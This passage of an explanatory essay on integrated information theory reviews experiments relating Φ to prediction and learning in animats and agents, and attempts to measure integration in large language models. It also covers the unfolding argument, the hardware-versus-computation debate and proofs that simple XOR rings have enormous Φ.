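A second group of experiments concerns how integration relates to prediction. Olesen and colleagues tracked Φ at each step as their animats played and compared it with *surprisal*, which is high when a sensor reading is improbable relative to the readings of perfect animats. Φ and surprisal often changed at the same moment, typically when the block first came into view, but not in a consistent direction. In Task 4, the two were positively correlated in 5,611 trials, negatively correlated in 4,489 and close to uncorrelated in 1,532. When the block appeared, Φ tended to rise if it had started low and fall if it had started high.

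The agents in Langer and colleagues' experiment make explicit predictions. They use *active inference*, a method in which an agent perceives and acts using a probabilistic model of its surroundings. At each step, the agent updates its beliefs about the current state of the world from its sensors. It then chooses actions that it expects to be informative or to bring about the readings it prefers, and adjusts the model based on what happens. *Free energy* measures how badly the model predicts. In this experiment it is −log q(o), where q(o) is the probability the agent had assigned to the reading o before receiving it.

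The agents drove around a racetrack, using two sensors to detect walls, and preferred readings that indicated no contact with a wall. Langer and colleagues trained 1,000 agents for each model size, from two to four nodes, and analyzed the second half of each agent's 50,000 steps. They had to simplify the learning problem because agents that learned every part of the model at once ended up repeating the same turn.

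Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher integrated information, and this relationship was stronger in larger models. Its strength also varied by measure. With four nodes, the measure in the style of IIT 2.0 had a strong negative rank correlation with free energy, while Φ under IIT 3.0 showed a similar but somewhat weaker trend. Because the IIT 3.0 and 4.0 measures depend on the current state, Langer and colleagues also compared them with the prediction error at single steps. These correlations were between 0 and −0.3 for Φ under IIT 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for Φ under IIT 4.0, and around zero for system integrated information, φ. *Multi-information*, which measures the total statistical dependence among a set of variables and is unrelated to IIT's partitions, did about as well as the best of the four integration measures. Langer and colleagues conclude that free energy seems to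 be related to the integration of information, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as IIT defines it.

Agents that predicted well did not necessarily drive well either. The correlation between free energy and success rate, the share of time an agent stayed off the walls, was between −0.11 and 0.02, depending on model size and the type of correlation. Some agents with very low free energy were almost always touching a wall, perhaps because a stuck agent's readings are easy to predict. After the researchers removed agents with a success rate below 2%, the correlations were between −0.1 and −0.33.

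An animat's transition table lists how its gates act on one another, but the table that Langer and colleagues analysed lists how an agent expects the state of the world to change after each action. Their table describes the agent's internal model, whereas IIT applies to the machine that runs the model. The Φ values from this table would therefore not give the agent's level of consciousness even if IIT were right.

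Other experiments suggest that integration can fall as a system learns. Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019), in *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, evolved animats whose gates changed with feedback during their lifetime. The brains had 16 units, and finding the main complex under IIT 3.0 would have taken about 24 hours for one animat at one moment, so they used stochastic interaction instead, treating every unit as its own part. In the 13 of 200 lines that learned well, this measure fell over an animat's lifetime. The abstract reports an increase, but the results and conclusions describe a decrease. Sheneman and colleagues suggest that learning streamlines the computation, so a practised animat has less to integrate.

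*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports that integration rose and then fell in cultured cortical neurons as they learned to infer the causes of their inputs. That study also used a proxy for Φ, and its proposal that integration generally peaks partway through learning is explicitly speculative. If the proposal is right, integration could correlate positively with learning in one experiment and negatively in another because the two captured different stages of the same process.

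## What do integration estimates for artificial networks show?

The animats had brains of a few logic gates, whereas a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of adjustable numbers. Any value of Φ for an LLM depends on the choice of units, states and time step, and some choices give zero.

### One pass or the whole loop

Most LLMs are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The top of the stack gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

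Within a single pass, signals travel only up the stack, so Φ is zero, as in any feedforward network, however large the model is.

The answer is less obvious across passes, because the chosen token returns to the bottom layer as input and affects what follows. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why large language models cannot possess consciousness* that Φ is still close to zero, since a transformer keeps no internal state between tokens unless something re-encodes it in the input. But this loop does re-encode state in the input at every step. A better reason to expect low integration is that the chosen token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom, so cutting the loop at one point would break it. Programs do store results from earlier tokens for reuse, but these feed only into higher layers.

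Nobody seems to have computed Φ across this loop. The state would have to include the whole text so far, because the next token depends on all of it. If the state were only the latest token, the system would have memory in Barrett and colleagues' sense, and IIT's formulas would not apply.

### Two measurements on language models

Two studies have measured quantities related to integration in working LLMs, both using one token as the time step. *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) applied IIT's calculations to a drastically simplified record of the models' activity. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy rather than Φ.

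| | Li | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Φ under IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 | Synergy and redundancy between pairs of units |
| Units | Four summary variables | Attention heads, or expert modules in one model |
| State of a unit | Above or below its average | Strength of its output |
| Text | People's answers to psychological tests, plus AI paraphrases | 100-token responses that the models wrote |
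| Main result | Φ did not reliably separate good answers from poor ones | Synergy was most dominant in the middle layers |

Li's texts were questions and already-scored answers from *theory-of-mind* tests, which ask what another person believes, intends or means. Li fed them into four open models and recorded a list of 4,096 or 8,192 numbers for each token. For each token of an answer, Li then took a weighted mixture of the lists for the question's tokens, so that the record also reflected the question.

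Those lists are far too long for an exact calculation. Li compressed each one to four values with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, and marked each value as above or below its average. That left 16 possible states. A single answer was too short to show how often each state follows every other, so Li joined answers, added chatbot paraphrases and searched for the combinations that came closest to meeting PyPhi's assumptions.

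Li set three criteria. Better answers should have higher Φ for more than 80% of the questions in a test, the difference should be statistically significant, and the IIT measures should predict the scores better than a plain summary of the same compressed data. In the main analysis, no case met all three. A few individual layers met the first two, but the plain summary usually predicted the scores better.

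When Li shuffled the entries in the lists, the last layer of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, met all three criteria on one test under IIT 4.0. Li calls this a tentative indication of consciousness, but it is very weak evidence. The comparison of layers alone covered more than 400 combinations of model, layer, test and version of IIT, so a few successes by chance would be unsurprising. PyPhi also failed to build a valid network under IIT 4.0 more often for Mixtral than for any other model, which left fewer samples.

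The negative result is also hard to interpret. Li takes IIT to predict higher Φ for better answers, but all the people who wrote the answers were conscious, and IIT doesn't obviously imply that someone who misses an ironic remark has lower Φ. The transition table also describes how one stretch of text follows another, rather than how the parts of the model affect each other. The method can therefore produce positive values, such as Li's examples of 0.37 under IIT 3.0 and 8.3 under IIT 4.0, from models whose single pass has a Φ of zero. Li accepts that even meeting all three criteria would not show that a model was conscious.

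Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to measure synergy and redundancy in each pair of heads. Redundancy is information that either head provides alone. ΦID is less closely related to Φ than its name suggests, because it does not search for a minimum partition. For each head, they averaged both quantities over all its pairs, then ranked the heads on each and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers tended to rank higher on synergy, and those in the early and late layers on redundancy. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were *experts*, specialised sub-networks, only some of which the model uses for each token.

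The pattern was absent at the start of Pythia-1B's training and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone does not explain it. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than doing so to random or redundant heads. In another model, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the more redundant half. Training on worked examples showed no such difference.

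Unlike Li's values, synergy identifies parts of a model that matter for what it does, but it doesn't show that those parts influence one another. Two attention heads in the same layer can't influence each other within a forward pass, and they may have synergy because both respond to the same text. Exact Φ depends on mutual influence, so high synergy doesn't necessarily mean high Φ.

Shin and colleagues used a looser proxy for Φ. They removed one attention head from GPT-2, an early LLM, and found that its predictions worsened only slightly or improved on four of five sentences. From this they inferred that Φ was low.

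### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues contend in *The unfolding argument* (2019) that no experiment could show that a network's Φ is related to consciousness, even if someone obtained a reliable value for it.

Doerig and colleagues start from the fact that evidence about consciousness comes from what subjects say and do. Over any limited period, a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, using fresh copies of the units for each time step instead of sending signals back. The original can have high Φ, but the unfolded version has none. If the original reports seeing red, so does the unfolded version. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories such as IIT are either false, if reports are a good guide to consciousness, or untestable, if they are not. The animats that played perfectly with a Φ of zero are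 a small example of successful behaviour without integration.

IIT's proponents accept the separation but reject the conclusion. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is about "being" rather than "doing", so functional criteria can't decide which systems have it. That explains why two systems that behave alike could differ in experience, but not how anyone could tell whether they do. A defender can appeal to evidence from humans, whose reports we already trust. If integration in the brain rises and falls with reported experience, we could extend the finding to other systems. A critic will reply that when a brain's integration changes, what it can do also changes, so the human evidence can't show which of the two matters for consciousness.

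*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network with a feedforward network. The recurrent network has four noisy units, each of which tends to switch on when an odd number of the other three are on. The feedforward network is a chain in which the first unit is randomly on or off with equal probability at each step, and each later unit makes a noisy copy of the one before it. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later. By then, the influences of the other units' starting states in the recurrent network have canceled out, leaving only the input's influence. He, Wu and colleagues chose the noise so that the two networks' input-output behavior matches exactly at this delay, with the output equal to the input about 58% of the time. System integrated information, φ, is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the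 chain.

They also proved that every recurrent network has a feedforward twin of this kind at any chosen delay. But the twins differ inside, and recording just one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. He and colleagues conclude that behaviour can't distinguish the two designs but experiments can. This answers part of the unfolding argument, because evidence can then settle whether a network has positive φ. It doesn't answer the other part, because the recording identifies the network without showing whether either one has experiences.

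Estimating φ requires nearly complete access to a network's internal units, though. If one of a network's four units goes unrecorded, networks whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings of single steps. The maximum φ for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so more data of the same kind would still leave φ uncertain across most of its possible range. Intervening on the network helps more than collecting more of these recordings. In a five-unit example with two hidden units, setting one hidden unit once distinguished two networks that no recording of the visible units could tell apart.

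Even with complete access to a network, φ can change abruptly when the network changes only slightly. IIT 4.0 selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, then reports the total loss from that cut. The reported value jumps when a small change leads to the selection of a different cut that severs a different number of connections. In one network, an arbitrarily small fall in the reliability of one unit reduced φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33. He and colleagues found 849 such jumps in 400 random networks, and nearly all of them changed φ by at least a quarter. This makes a single estimate of φ fragile, although a claim that φ is above some threshold can still hold on both sides of a jump. A defender of IIT can also reply that the instability need not carry over to Φ, because the full structure of distinctions and relations changed by only 0.02% in the example above.

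He and colleagues also tested LLMs with up to 7.6 billion parameters, but those tests examined circuits, the small sets of attention heads that carry out a particular task, and did not measure φ.

### Hardware or computation

All of these measurements treat the language model as the system, but IIT applies to the machine that runs it. IIT's proponents therefore hold that Φ depends on how the machine's chips affect one another.

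In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues (2024) compared a small network of simple units with a basic computer that simulated it and so behaved in the same way. The network had a Φ of 391 under IIT 4.0, whereas the computer broke up into separate complexes, each with a Φ below 6. *What we are is more than what we do* makes the more general claim that a computer would probably break up into many small pieces whatever software it ran. Under IIT, an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious if its parts affected one another much as neurons do.

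In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain why the chips that run transformers are poor candidates for high integration. These chips move data between memory and general-purpose processors on a fixed schedule. The transistors that compute one attention head don't constrain those that compute another, even when the algorithm makes the heads depend on each other. Neuromorphic chips might be more integrated because they combine memory and processing and let each artificial neuron fire at its own time. If so, the same model could have a different Φ on different hardware.

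This reasoning about real chips is plausible, but it is not a calculation. Nobody has compared the possible descriptions of a commercial processor, including coarser ones whose units are large groups of transistors. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that integration at such a coarser level would require interventions on one module to alter activity throughout the machine.

The opposing view is *computational functionalism*, which holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever physical system carries it out. On this view, a faithful simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious, and measurements of the model are relevant in a way that facts about transistors are not. Chandaria and colleagues accordingly count the synergistic core as evidence of information integration at the computational level, not the level of physical causes.

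The philosopher David Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that respond identically. The person behaves as before and insists that nothing has changed. It seems implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing. IIT's proponents can agree that it doesn't, provided that each device affects its neighbours as the old neuron did. But if a central computer works out all the responses instead, IIT implies that experience can largely disappear while the person sincerely reports that it is all still there. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats a brain and its digital simulation as a vastly larger version of a pair of small, functionally equivalent networks, one with positive Φ and one with zero Φ.

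Finding this consequence absurd is a reason to reject IIT, but it may not trouble people who think that simulating a brain needn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm makes nothing wet. Measuring more networks won't settle that disagreement. In illustrative assessments of current LLMs, Chandaria and colleagues obtained probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and how much weight they gave each kind of theory. They stress that this range shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

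### Simple rings with enormous Φ

IIT assigns very little consciousness to a computer that runs a sophisticated program, but a great deal to some systems that do almost nothing. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved this for rings of exclusive-or (XOR) gates under IIT 4.0. Each unit takes input from itself and its two clockwise neighbours, and switches on when an odd number of the three are on. The results hold for any ring of at least eight units, as long as the number of units is not a multiple of three.

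Mayeux first showed that the ring counts as one system, because its φ is at least 4 while every smaller group of its units has a φ below 4. Φ, rather than φ, grows without limit as the ring gets larger. When all units are on, every unbroken arc of three or more units is a distinction, and many arcs share any given unit. Any two or more distinctions that share a unit in the same state form a relation, so the number of relations grows very quickly. In a ring of 20 units, the proof uses 81 arcs through one unit, which give about 2 × 10^24 relations. Each relation may add very little to Φ, but the total is still at least 26 million. For 40 units, it is at least 1.8 × 10^46. AI assistants wrote the formal proofs under Mayeux's direction, and the proof-checking program Lean verified them.

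In the state Mayeux used for this bound, all units in the ring are on, and they stay on because three is an odd number. Like the two copying units that stay off forever, the ring would therefore score zero on Φ*, Φ_G and the other measures based on observed activity.

Critics regard such cases as refuting the theory. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used an earlier definition of Φ to argue that simple arrangements of XOR gates could exceed any level of Φ one might assign to a human brain. He thought such an arrangement was plainly not more conscious than a person, and concluded that Φ does not measure consciousness. Mayeux's proof rules out one possible reply, that such a network might not count as a single system under the current theory.

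In his reply to Aaronson, Tononi accepted that a large grid of simple units would be conscious. He argued that intuitions about which systems are conscious should give way to a theory that explains the human case. According to Barrett and colleagues, his supporters associate grids with the experience of space because a grid's connected patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a visual scene. On this account, a grid would have something like a bare sense of spatial extension, without thoughts or objects. One would also expect regular wiring in the parts of the brain that support spatial experience.

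Barrett and colleagues also reject the idea that higher Φ simply means more consciousness. They would replace the single number with several quantities that describe different aspects of a conscious state. A ring could then have an immense Φ without being more awake or having richer experiences than a person. This makes the result easier to accept, but it departs from IIT 4.0, in which Φ is the quantity of consciousness. No one can say whether a ring of practical size would have a higher Φ than a brain, because the brain's Φ is unknown.
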